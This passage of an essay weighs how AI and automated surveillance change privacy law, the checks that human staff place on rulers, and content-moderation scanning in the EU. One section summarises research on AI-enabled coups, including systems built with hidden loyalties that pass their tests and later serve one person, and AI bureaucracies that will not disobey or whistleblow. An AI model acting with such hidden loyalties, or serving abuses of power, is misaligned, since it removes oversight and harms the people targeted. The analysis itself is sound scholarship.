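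Other thresholds have similar problems. In *Chatrie*, the government wanted police to have some hours of location data without Fourth Amendment scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether a six-hour limit would let an officer request the morning's data, wait half an hour and then request the afternoon's. Readers can at least check Bankston and Soltani's figures, whereas Alito's opinion relied on falling costs without giving any figures. Bankston and Soltani also offer the tenfold rule as only one tool among several. A sudden fall in price is a good reason to reconsider an old permission, but it isn't enough to determine whether that permission still makes sense.

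### Cheap surveillance that intrudes less

Ric Simmons, a law professor, thinks that judges who worry about falling costs have the matter backwards. If police can gather the same evidence for less money, that is a benefit, and a court should count it in the technique's favour. He proposes weighing a method of surveillance with a formula:

(C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>P</sub>) × X = E(S<sub>1</sub>) + P(S<sub>2</sub>)

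C<sub>A</sub> is the administrative cost, meaning money, time and equipment, and C<sub>P</sub> is the loss of privacy. E is the chance that the method produces evidence leading to a conviction, and P is the chance that it prevents a crime. S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> weight these chances by the seriousness of the crimes. X is the method's productivity, or how much crime control society gets for what it gives up. Simmons wants the law to make productive methods easy for the police to use and unproductive ones hard.

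Replacing a police officer in a park with a camera sharply reduces administrative costs. People lose about as much privacy, since the camera records what the officer would have seen. The recording is better evidence, though a camera probably deters slightly less crime. Productivity therefore rises. According to Simmons, Alito erred in *Jones* by treating the money saved as a sign of greater intrusion instead of a benefit.

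Simmons considers price too crude a guide to intrusion. Tapping a phone for thirty days is fairly cheap and reveals a great deal, more than an expensive thirty-day stakeout of a house. But he sees why someone might think high cost protected people. It partly limits the use of expensive methods, because police will not spend a month following a man unless they already have good reason to suspect him.

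Simmons's best examples are what he calls binary searches, which tell the police only whether something illegal is present. A dog trained to smell drugs reveals nothing else about what is in a car, whereas an officer searching by hand sees everything. Simmons cites estimates that only 26 to 44 per cent of dogs' alerts are correct. Suppose a dog sniffs 100 cars and alerts to ten. Officers will search about six or seven cars that contain no drugs, but they will leave the other 90 alone. The law professor Jane Bambauer makes a similar case for data in *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing* (2015), arguing that filtering can give police more relevant information and less that is irrelevant.

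In the later book *Smart Surveillance*, Simmons also questions why anyone should want to restore the old balance. Nobody has shown that people had the right amount of privacy before modern technology. Courts did not insist on that amount when hijackings led the United States to search every airline passenger from 1970, without individual suspicion. This is a fair challenge to the cost view. Nobody chose the old cost of surveillance, which depended on wages and technology. It protected burglars as well as everyone else, and it did little for anyone the police were determined to watch.

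Yet Simmons's formula requires putting a dollar value on privacy, and he accepts that reasonable people will disagree about that value. The police are badly placed to set it, because they pay the administrative cost while other people lose the privacy. *An Economic Understanding of Search and Seizure Law* (Kerr, 2016) explains search law as a way of accounting for this harm to other people, which police often discount. High prices used to limit some of this harm by accident, so the law has to limit more of it as prices fall. Simmons also concedes that his park example becomes less convincing as the cameras multiply. If they cover every public place in a city, it is hard to argue that they take away no more privacy than an officer on foot.

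Whether a cheap method makes policing less intrusive depends largely on what the police would have done without it. The dog spares 90 drivers a search only if officers would otherwise have searched all 100 cars. If they would have waved every car through, the dog adds six or seven searches of innocent people. The same problem arises with facial recognition in Peterborough. Software that checks 56,534 faces and deletes the data of those it does not match is much less intrusive than officers stopping 56,534 people to ask their names. But no police force would have paid officers to do that, and most of those people would have walked past without being identified.

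## The view that machines are gentler and fairer watchers

The police in Peterborough learned nothing about the tens of thousands of people whose faces their software checked and discarded. People who hold the third view think this makes machines better watchers. A machine does not leer, gossip, bear grudges or tire towards the end of a shift, and it can delete everything irrelevant before a person sees it.

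Macnish gives the example of John, a camera operator who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. She would probably have noticed him and stayed away if he had been standing in the street, but because he is behind a camera, he learns something she would rather he didn't know. Software would not follow Jessica around town because she was John's former girlfriend. Macnish calls an operator "blinkered" if he sees only the screens that software has flagged, and a blinkered John would see Jessica only if she did something the software was looking for.

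Human watchers also miss a lot. Macnish reports that Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors in 2007, and that Worcester later had one operator for as many as 100. In 2012, he thought an operator who saw only what software flagged would still miss too many real threats, because the software could recognise only a few kinds of suspicious behaviour. Vision models that can follow a description in ordinary words have weakened that objection.

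### When only a machine reads

In December 2005, during the American debate over warrantless government surveillance, the federal judge Richard Posner argued in the Washington Post that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy" (Posner 2005, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*). He reasoned that computers searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers of possible intelligence value, which kept most of it from human readers. He added that a computer "is not a sentient being", a line the blog TeachPrivacy quoted with alarm. City Journal's *Talking Sense on Spying* similarly argued that the law should not equate computer interception of bulk data with surveillance.

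People had already debated this point about Gmail, which scanned users' messages. An article in The Register (2004) replied that people write the programs, so a computer that learns a message's contents and acts on them invades privacy just as a human reader would.

Posner's premise can also support limits on the police. Tokson, in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, agrees that people lose no privacy the law should recognise when only automated systems process their information. But he uses this to attack the third-party doctrine on disclosures to companies. If only a server handles an email, the sender has not disclosed it to anyone, and the police should still need a warrant. The majority in *Smith v. Maryland* assumed the opposite when it treated a phone company's equipment like a human operator. A government that relies on both Posner and *Smith* contradicts itself, because it counts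 a computer as a human observer when the computer handles a suspect's messages but not when it scans for the police.

A federal appeals court ruling fits Tokson's view. The court held that police violated a Google user's rights by opening email attachments, even though an automated system had flagged them as child pornography (Lancaster, 2021, *9th Circuit*).

Posner's argument has weakened as the software has improved. A program that searches for phone numbers passes on very little, but a language model could read a year of someone's emails and write a paragraph about the state of her marriage. Anyone who reads that paragraph learns the most private thing in the emails, even though nobody has read them. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, similarly argues that the intelligence of an eavesdropper, whether human or machine, matters because it determines the quality of the information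 that the eavesdropper flags or keeps.

### Three accounts of privacy

The philosophical question behind this dispute is whether people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them, or as soon as someone could. Suppose a woman emails her sister that she is thinking of leaving her husband. Software scans the email for threats and finds none, and nobody ever reads it.

On the access account, privacy depends on what other people find out, so the woman has lost no privacy, even if the software keeps a copy for ten years. Bambauer (2024) takes a similar position about the law in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, arguing that the important moment is when data reach the officials who make decisions.

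A broader version of the access account counts what other people could find out. By that standard, the woman loses privacy if the software keeps a copy of the email that someone could open, but not if it deletes the email at once. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, agrees with Posner that automated processing does not usually harm privacy, but he reads the American wiretapping statute as requiring at least the potential for human awareness. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note about foreign intelligence surveillance, proposes a similar test of "human observability". In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier also rejects the idea that monitoring counts only when a person looks, and gives the example of the British agency GCHQ, which collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users.

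A federal appeals court went furthest in this direction in 2021. Baltimore's police kept 45 days of aerial footage of the city, but were allowed to look at it only after a violent crime that the cameras had probably caught. According to Bambauer, the court held that the police had searched every resident, because officers could in theory have looked at anyone.

On the control account, privacy means having a say over who gets information about you and what they do with it. The scan is a loss of privacy if the woman did not agree to it, even though nobody read the email. This explains why the writer in *The Register* objected to the claim that Gmail's scanning was harmless but was happy for an internet provider to filter spam with consent. It is hard to decide what counts as agreement. Justice Marshall's complaint in *Smith*, that people who need a telephone have no real choice, applies equally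 to people who need an email account.

The domination account comes from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A tenant whose landlord has a key and follows no rules about using it will be careful not to annoy him. The law professor Neil Richards, whom Bambauer quotes, writes that "privacy is about power." On the domination account, whether anyone reads the woman's email matters less than who can open the stored copy or change what the software looks for, and whether she can hold those people accountable.

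Posner seems right about the simplest case, in which software scans a message, reports nothing and keeps nothing. The domination account best explains why the same scan can seem harmless in a spam filter and alarming when an intelligence agency runs it. But it also makes every government database suspect, including tax records, unless the account's defenders can say which checks on officials are enough.

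### A device that detects only cocaine

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a federal agent tested white powder that a freight company's employees had found in a damaged parcel. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search, because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding cocaine.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, imagined a device that could instantly tell the police whether anyone they aimed it at was carrying cocaine. If it also worked through walls, he wrote, nothing in the Constitution would stop officers from "cruising through a residential neighborhood" and identifying every home that contained the drug. Later cases have limited this only in part. The Court ruled in 2005 that a drug dog's sniff at a car is not a search. In 2013 it ruled that using a dog on someone's porch is a search because the police had trespassed,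 but officers could use Brennan's device from the street without trespassing.

The device is hard to object to on the narrow access account, because the police learn only that a neighbour with no cocaine has none, and she loses almost nothing. Brennan thought the majority had also ignored how accurate such a technique was and whether the police used it randomly or selectively.

When few people are guilty, even a device that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the police aim the device at a million people, of whom 1,000 are carrying cocaine, and it gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. It will flag 990 of the carriers but also 9,990 people without cocaine, so about nine alerts in ten will be wrong. For half the alerts to be right, it could flag only about one innocent person in a thousand. Better engineering could answer this objection, as Peterborough's single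 false alert suggests.

The objection about selective use would remain, as would a more basic one. In the late 1990s, the law professor Lawrence Lessig noticed that a search of this kind needs no suspicion, like the general searches that the Fourth Amendment's framers hated, but unlike them it disrupts nobody's life and finds only contraband. Lessig thought people today would have to choose whether they want protection from intrusion or from the power to search everyone. The framers never had to make that choice, because in their time searching everyone meant intruding on them.

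### Filtered dragnets

Bambauer calls a digital search a "filtered dragnet" if it meets three conditions. It starts with a crime and looks for the person responsible, rather than starting with a person and looking for a crime. The police learn about someone only when that person is very likely to be guilty. Even then, the search withholds details unlikely to matter to the case. A drug dog meets only the second condition, at best. It fails the third because once it barks, officers search the whole car and see everything else in it.

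Few current methods avoid revealing information about innocent people. Police found the Golden State Killer, a Californian murderer, through a relative's DNA, so they also learned about someone who was not the killer. Bambauer argues that imperfect methods can still harm innocent people less than ordinary detective work does. Before the police in *Chatrie*, a robbery case, turned to Google's location data, they had investigated two innocent men, one because of a false tip about an ex-boyfriend and the other because he owned the same kind of car as the robber. She suspects that this was worse for the two men than the location search was for the eighteen innocent phone users whose anonymous data the police received.

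She adds that the police never learned the names of any of the eighteen. But according to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google named three users, and two of them were not Chatrie. The comparison may still favour the location search, though by less than she suggests.

The Supreme Court ruled that such searches fall under the Fourth Amendment, but it did not ban them (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). Requiring a warrant would also do little to restrain a true filtered dragnet, because a judge issues a warrant when there is probable cause to suspect someone, and a filtered dragnet identifies people only when there is probable cause.

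### Perfect enforcement of bad laws

Bambauer thinks filtered dragnets are dangerous because they are effective at detecting crime. She describes American criminal justice as an unspoken compromise in which the laws are broad, the sentences are harsh and the police choose whom to pursue, but most offenders escape. She estimates that probably fewer than 20 per cent of violent crimes lead to a prosecution. If the police could detect nearly every offence, almost anyone could face prison, and people's freedom would depend on officials' mercy.

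A perfect filter protects only the people whom legislators count as innocent. Where abortion is a crime, location data could identify women who visited a clinic. Bambauer offers conservatives a parallel example, in which the government searches location and payment records for people without a gun licence who cross a state line, spend heavily at a gun show and drive straight home. More than a dozen American states still had laws against gay sex in 2003, when the Supreme Court struck them down. Couples had been able to live under those laws largely because the police could not see what they did at home.

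People's reactions to sniffer dogs suggest that some complaints about privacy are really complaints about the law. Bambauer reports that people consider a bomb-sniffing dog less invasive than a drug-sniffing one, though being sniffed is the same experience.

She would therefore let the police use filtered dragnets but have courts limit their uses. Judges would allow arrest and imprisonment only for seriously harmful conduct and require punishments to fit the crime. The police would also have to use their tools evenly, rather than investigating every robbery near a rich school while ignoring those near a poor one.

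Bambauer calls this plan "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. She also warns that better detection and narrower laws have to arrive together, but police are already acquiring the tools while the laws remain broad. Her test for what deserves prison may not protect the people who need it most. One criterion is whether the conduct is rare, on the grounds that a community has not really condemned something that many of its members do. But an unpopular minority's religious practice may also be rare. The other criterion is whether the conduct harms others, which is what the two sides in the abortion debate disagree about.

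### The same rule for everyone

A machine may apply a reasonable law more fairly than a person would. Macnish cites the philosopher Emrys Westacott's example of a speed camera, which, unlike a traffic officer, is in principle unaffected by a driver's race, class or manner. In the control rooms Norris and Armstrong studied, teenagers made up 39 per cent of the people operators followed and 65 per cent of those they followed for no obvious reason, but only 18 per cent of arrests. Macnish cautions that the study is small and old, so it may not describe operators today. Bambauer adds that once a filter is running, the police find it harder to overlook a rich or well-connected suspect.

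But software can inherit its makers' assumptions. Macnish describes a system for spotting abandoned bags that inferred from people's movements whether a bag's owner had left it with a companion. Walking speed and tolerance of crowding vary between places. People walk at an average of 65 metres a minute in Riyadh, for example, and 84 in Canada. A model based on Western crowds might fail to identify two people from elsewhere as companions and treat their bag as a threat. A flaw in the code affects everyone the system watches, not just the people on one prejudiced operator's screens.

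Such a flaw can also be mistaken for success. Macnish imagines a city with 5,000 shoplifters, 2,000 of them teenagers. If operators have mostly filmed teenagers, software that learns from their recordings could catch all 2,000 and miss the other 3,000. The arrest figures would then seem to confirm that teenagers were the problem.

Defenders can reply that the software's errors should be compared with people's. Bambauer puts the error rate of facial recognition in the field below 10 per cent, against 20 per cent or more for eyewitnesses at line-ups. Engineers can also adjust software so that it makes false matches equally often for each racial group, which nobody can do with a witness.

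Even accurate software is unfair if it searches an unfair selection of people. A DNA database that contains only people the police have arrested exposes them and their relatives to suspicion that others escape. Bambauer's solution is to search the largest possible database, which makes the search fairer by putting more people under surveillance.

### Changing what the filter looks for

A filter protects people only while its target stays the same. Using a system beyond its original purpose is known as function creep. Macnish asks whether an institution could use the abandoned-bag technology to find lost children, or to single out members of a religious group. Posner's article described military agencies moving into domestic intelligence. He took this as a sign of gaps in the country's defences, while Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) took it as a sign that officials tend to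 watch everyone because they can.

Apple's plan to scan photos being uploaded to iCloud shows how small a change could give surveillance software a new target. The software, which Apple abandoned after criticism, would have turned each photo into a code and compared it with a list of codes for known images of child abuse. The codes do not show what the pictures contain, so someone able to add to the list could have made the same software search for a protest poster.

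Macnish sees an advantage in software because programmers may be able to remove a prejudice from every camera overnight. But they could add one just as quickly. In the control rooms Norris and Armstrong studied, a manager who wanted operators to start following people to a mosque would have had to tell them. With a software filter, the manager might have to tell only the engineer who edits it.

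## The view that surveillance staff check their superiors

A manager who has to tell forty camera operators to follow people to a mosque gives forty people a chance to object. Some might refuse, some might do the job badly, and one might call a newspaper. People who hold this view think the possibility of such resistance restrains institutions more than most of their formal rules do. Those in charge need other people to carry out their orders, but an institution that replaces those people with software no longer needs their agreement.

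### From La Boétie to robot soldiers

The idea is much older than computers. In the mid-sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man could rule over multitudes who could easily overpower him. He answered that they do his work for him. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit from serving those six, and six thousand serve the six hundred. La Boétie argued that if they stopped, the tyrant would fall without a fight. He also asked where the tyrant got enough eyes to spy on his subjects, if they did not lend him their own.

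David Hume noticed that this holds even for rule by force. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the slave soldiers who protected him, "like men, by their opinion". *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with this passage. The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a handbook for resistance, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). It traces each source of a ruler's power, from skilled labour to the ability to punish, back to people who could withhold their help. Its 198 methods include stalling by officials and deliberate inefficiency by the police.

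The philosopher Hannah Arendt asked what would happen if a ruler stopped needing help. Her *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an early version of her book *On Violence* (1970), separates power from violence. Power is what people have when they act together, so it depends on numbers. Violence depends on tools, which are useless to a government whose soldiers will not use them. In the Hungarian uprising, she writes, the weapons changed hands within hours. During the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals in secret, which he would not have had to do if commands had been enough.

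Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers. In a passage from her book quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that they "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, Berkowitz (2022) connects the remark with today's AI and drones.

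In the preceding sentence, Arendt writes that even a totalitarian ruler needs a power base, which she identifies as "the secret police and its net of informers". She saw the people who watch as the last ones a dictator could not do without. Robot soldiers alone would not end his dependence on them, because he would still need people to identify targets.

### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany shows how large that group could be. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and somewhere between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers, in a country of just over 16 million. Using the higher figure for informers, about one resident in sixty worked for the Stasi in some way. The same proportions in today's United States would mean around 1.9 million full-time employees and 3.9 million informers.

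Informers did much of the Stasi's collecting by reporting what colleagues and neighbours said. Its officers opened letters, transcribed tapes and kept the files, work that was mostly sifting and judging information. The Stasi had to recruit and vet all these people, and watch them too, since each knew something the state wanted to hide. Phones and apps now collect more than the informers could, and language models can read what they collect.

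This argument differs from the one about cost, although both depend on the number of staff surveillance requires. A government rich enough to pay 91,000 officers still could not be sure they would obey. If officers worked for nothing, high cost would no longer protect people from surveillance, but the officers' consciences still would. An expensive machine would preserve the protection of high cost but remove the protection of conscience.

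### The automated tax agency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) makes this argument in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He works at OpenAI but wrote the piece in a personal capacity in March, after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. He writes that authoritarian regimes have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy, and that the Soviet KGB went through repeated purges to keep its staff loyal. He argues that AI could supply a bureaucracy whose agents are loyal to whoever trains or prompts the models and "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order".

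Barak asks readers to imagine that AI has replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. Its leaders could then open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. The government already has the legal power to audit and punish people, so this would not require robots or genius-level AI. He thinks current models can already do much of the agency's work, or nearly can.

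Barak argues that even a well-designed AI agent might not refuse to take part in an abuse, because it might not know about it. Suppose that one taxpayer in a thousand is a journalist, and that a tax agency's leaders secretly arrange for journalists to make up a fifth of all audits. Each audit may be lawful by itself, and the abuse lies in the choice of whom to audit. An agent that receives a single file sees only a journalist with a doubtful deduction, which is a good reason for an audit. A human auditor who handles twenty files sees about four journalists where she would normally see none. She also talks with other auditors over lunch and reads in the news that the president has been attacking the press.

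The agent is ignorant because of how the agency has divided up the work. A model with access to every file could find the pattern faster than any auditor. But the leaders who choose the targets also choose what each agent sees, and they can keep thousands of agents from sharing information far more easily than they could keep as many human staff from talking.

Dwarkesh Patel has a broader worry. He expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in government, the military and private firms within twenty years, and he fears a state that already has a monopoly on force also having "extremely obedient employees". Alignment is researchers' term for the effort to make AI systems follow someone's intentions. Patel points out that successful alignment would produce such employees, so it matters a great deal whose intentions the systems follow.

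Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to coups in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and the paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could openly replace staff with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty, so that systems pass their tests and later act for him. Or a few officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan better than everyone else. A hidden loyalty is especially hard to guard against because even the people operating the system would not know there was anything to report.

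In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) calls the restraints that staff impose "implicit guardrails". Employees may refuse an unethical task, tell the public about it or quit, and an institution will fail if everyone quits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds a collective restraint. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. An officer may have relatives in the district he watches, and replacing him with software removes that tie.

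In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei applies the argument to only one of his two main examples. He warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans are more likely to object to. On surveillance, he returns to his worry about what AI can piece together from available data and does not mention analysts who might have refused to help. The difference makes some sense, since a soldier can plainly see that an order to fire on a crowd is wrong, while an order to match two databases can look like routine office work.

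### A ruler, an officer and a machine

Political scientists have used mathematical models to study what a ruler loses by depending on staff. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) study the agencies that stop opponents from organising, largely through surveillance. The ruler has to delegate this work to a security agent with his own interests. The agent can enrich himself through what Dragu and Przeworski call politics, using his influence to take some of what the ruler gains from holding power, or through corruption, which brings him money without reducing the ruler's gains.

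They find, surprisingly, that both men do better when politics is the agent's only option than when he can choose between politics and corruption, and that the ruler is also more likely to stay in power.

A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. In this model, the ruler gives the agent a share instead of losing it to him.

1. Staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler. He has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if nobody watches the opposition, and a 90 per cent chance if his security chief watches it diligently.
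2. Diligence costs the chief 10 in effort. The ruler cannot tell whether the chief is working, only whether the regime survives, so he promises him a share of the gains if it does.
3. Working hard raises the chief's chance of collecting his share by 40 percentage points. He will therefore work only if 0.4 × share is at least 10, which means a share of 25.
4. The ruler then keeps 75 nine times out of ten, or 67.5 on average. That beats the 50 he could expect with nobody watching, so he pays.
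5. Now suppose that the chief could spend his time collecting bribes worth 10 instead. Diligence costs him 20 in all, so he wants a share of 50. This would leave the ruler with 45 on average, so the ruler stops paying and the chief takes the bribes.

A machine that does the chief's job equally well, and costs 2 to run, changes the result.

| Who watches the opposition | Ruler's chance of survival | Ruler's average gain | Chief's average gain |
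|---|---|---|---|
| Chief with no chance of bribes | 90% | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Chief who can take bribes | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Machine | 90% | 88 | – |

A ruler who automates surveillance no longer has to share anything with surveillance officers, and he gains most if his old agency was corrupt. Corrupt officers also checked his power, though nobody would deliberately create such a check. Some people welcome automated surveillance because machines take no bribes, but in a dictatorship this helps the dictator.

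The same calculation can include conscience. Suppose that the chief cannot take bribes, but the ruler orders him to spy on his own church, which troubles him as much as another 20 of effort. He would now want a share of 75, leaving the ruler with only 22.5, so the ruler does better to drop the order. Nobody outside the palace would hear of it. If the ruler uses the machine instead, he has no such reason to drop the order.

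### Refusal, mercy and disclosure

Writers who make this argument often run together several things that staff can do, and automation need not affect them equally.

Refusal stops an order only if enough people join in or the ruler cannot replace those who do. Officials can also refuse without saying so. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) observes that some officials know better than their superiors which protests the state can control, and that this gives them room to defy orders. An officer can report that a protest was too big to break up, and a minister in the capital can't easily prove otherwise. Automated collection weakens this kind of refusal even while the officers keep their jobs, because the minister can look at the video himself, though officers can still refuse openly until machines can take over the remaining steps.

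One official can show mercy alone, without challenging the institution. A benefits officer who accepts a late form from a widow may fully support the deadline. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that front-line officials determine what a policy becomes for each person through their attention, leniency and judgment. An official could soften a rule in one case, but once programmers have encoded the rule, nobody weighs the person's situation. Programmers can write exceptions, but only for situations they anticipate. Mercy is therefore the first of these checks to disappear, and this can happen in a well-run democracy where no one has given an improper order.

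Disclosure also takes only one person, but that person needs evidence. With automation, an engineer who can see the whole target list could reveal more than a thousand clerks with one file each, but there are far fewer engineers than clerks. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a secret programme in a given year, whatever the others do. With 10,000 employees, the chance that at least one speaks out is 63 per cent. With 50 employees, it is 0.5 per cent. To make up the difference, each of the 50 would have to be about 200 times as likely to speak out. Engineers may well be bolder than clerks, or understand better what they are looking at, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

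### Obedient people and unreliable machines

Surveillance staff often do as they are told. Arendt, who placed so much weight on the withdrawal of support, also thought the "instinct of submission" was at least as prominent in people as the will to power. The Stasi's staffing figures can also be read as evidence of submission, since tens of thousands of people worked there. Patel recounts how the US National Security Agency stretched a law about records "relevant" to an investigation to cover every phone record in the country, and ran the programme for years with secret court approval. Regimes also recruit people who agree with them. And staff who use their own judgment may use it badly, like the control-room operators who followed teenagers for no obvious reason.

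Defenders can reply that staff may restrain a ruler without ever refusing an order. In the church example, the ruler never gives the order because he expects trouble, so there is no refusal to record. Known refusals would then understate how much rulers hold back. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because few refusals could mean that rulers are careful or that staff are obedient.

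Dependence on staff can also make a ruler harsher. *Repressive agent defections* (2019) formally models leaders who cannot repress alone and whose agents may shirk. It finds that leaders have an incentive to use repression strategically, to change how likely they seem to lose power and so deter their agents from defecting. A leader with reliable machines would have less need to repress for this reason, but would be more able to repress for others.

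Another objection is that automation never removes everyone. Engineers maintain the models, administrators write the instructions, and companies supply the data and computing power. Any of them could refuse, and an engineer who shuts down a system stops far more surveillance than a clerk who refuses to work. In La Boétie's terms, though, the ruler has kept his six close associates and dismissed the six thousand subordinates beneath them. Despots have long managed small inner circles by paying them well and watching them closely. Hume's sultan had to win over his mamelukes, but doing so did little for the rest of Egypt. Whether the remaining few restrain a ruler depends on whether he can replace them and whether they answer to anyone else.

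Automated systems may not obey a ruler either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, because AI agents do not respond to the reasons that move people. A ruler cannot threaten a program with prison as he can an officer, and autonomous agents could undermine his regime or break his laws. A comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that a leader who used AI to take power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it.

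This may deter some rulers, but perhaps not many. In the invented example, the ruler keeps everything if he uses the machine, so he prefers it to an honest security chief as long as it gives him better than about a 70 per cent chance of survival, even though the chief would give him 90. An unreliable machine is also a poor substitute for a reluctant clerk as a check on the ruler. The clerk disobeys because she thinks the order is wrong, so her disobedience tends to help the person on the list. A machine that departs from its instructions might just as easily add names to the list as leave them off, unless its developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

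## Whether cheaper monitoring brings more monitoring

If wages and reluctant employees used to limit surveillance, institutions should watch more people once software does the watching, and the people in charge should gain more control over everyone else. It is fairly easy to check whether monitoring has increased, but harder to check whether control has, because an institution that sees more can't necessarily do more about it.

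### From complaints to scanning

For years, social media moderators mostly looked at posts that other users had reported. By Facebook's own count, its software found about 24 per cent of the hate speech the company removed in late 2017 before any user complained about it. Three years later, the figure was about 95 per cent. To find bad posts before anyone complains, software has to check the good ones too, so the company had moved from reviewing mostly reported posts to scanning nearly everything people published.

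The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures. TikTok reported 112 million removals in a single disclosure, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8 per cent of the violating content without a person reviewing it first, and TikTok puts the accuracy of those decisions at 97.6 per cent. If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals, the software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

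Platforms look less accurate when users challenge their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and that the platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them. This doesn't contradict TikTok's figure, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. The same release reports that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, while the rest removed content reported as illegal. A company that can scan cheaply can enforce any rule it likes, not only rules against the serious crimes that people usually cite to defend scanning.

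TikTok has been cutting its human moderators. In August 2025 the BBC reported that the company was putting hundreds of British moderators' jobs at risk while moving work to other European offices and investing in AI. It also planned to replace a Berlin team of about 150 with AI and contractors. These cuts leave fewer moderators, who have sometimes spoken out about how platforms work.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows that cheap software doesn't always lead to more moderation. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user to complain, much as it had in its early days. A study by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar, cited in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found that Meta's policy changes cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by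 74 per cent during 2025. The company had changed its mind about what to remove, though its software had not become more expensive. But the study's figure doesn't measure how many posts the software scanned, and a company that still scans posts for terrorism could quickly start looking for other things again.

### Private messages

Companies also scan private messages and files, mainly for images of child sexual abuse. They mostly scan for known images, as Apple's abandoned plan would have done. No company ever employed people to look through all its users' mail, so software made a new kind of monitoring possible rather than automating an old one.

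Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). One person looking at an item a second without a break would need about 300 years to check that many. LinkedIn checked more than 24 million images and videos from the EU that year and found one illegal image.

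The software makes more mistakes when it has to interpret what it sees. Google's reviewers checked 1,834 items that its matching software had flagged and rejected only ten. The social app Yubo also uses software to look for grooming, in which adults approach children online in order to abuse them. Its moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the cases flagged as grooming in 2024, down from 20 per cent the year before. Meta's reported error rate of 0.12 per cent is lower than either, but it counts only items that Meta restored after a user appealed, so it leaves out mistakes that no one appealed.

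EU privacy law normally forbids companies to inspect private messages. A temporary exception from 2021 let them look for child abuse, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 while governments and the European Parliament argued over permanent rules. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning anyway, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028, as CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

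Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law, which its critics call "Chat Control". The Council, which represents national governments, and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed only at suspects. The Parliament also insists on a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Reuter (2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*) reported on 2 December that the talks were due to end on 8 December but the two sides still disagreed on important points.

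At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Ireland, which is leading the talks for the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on people's phones before they are encrypted. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

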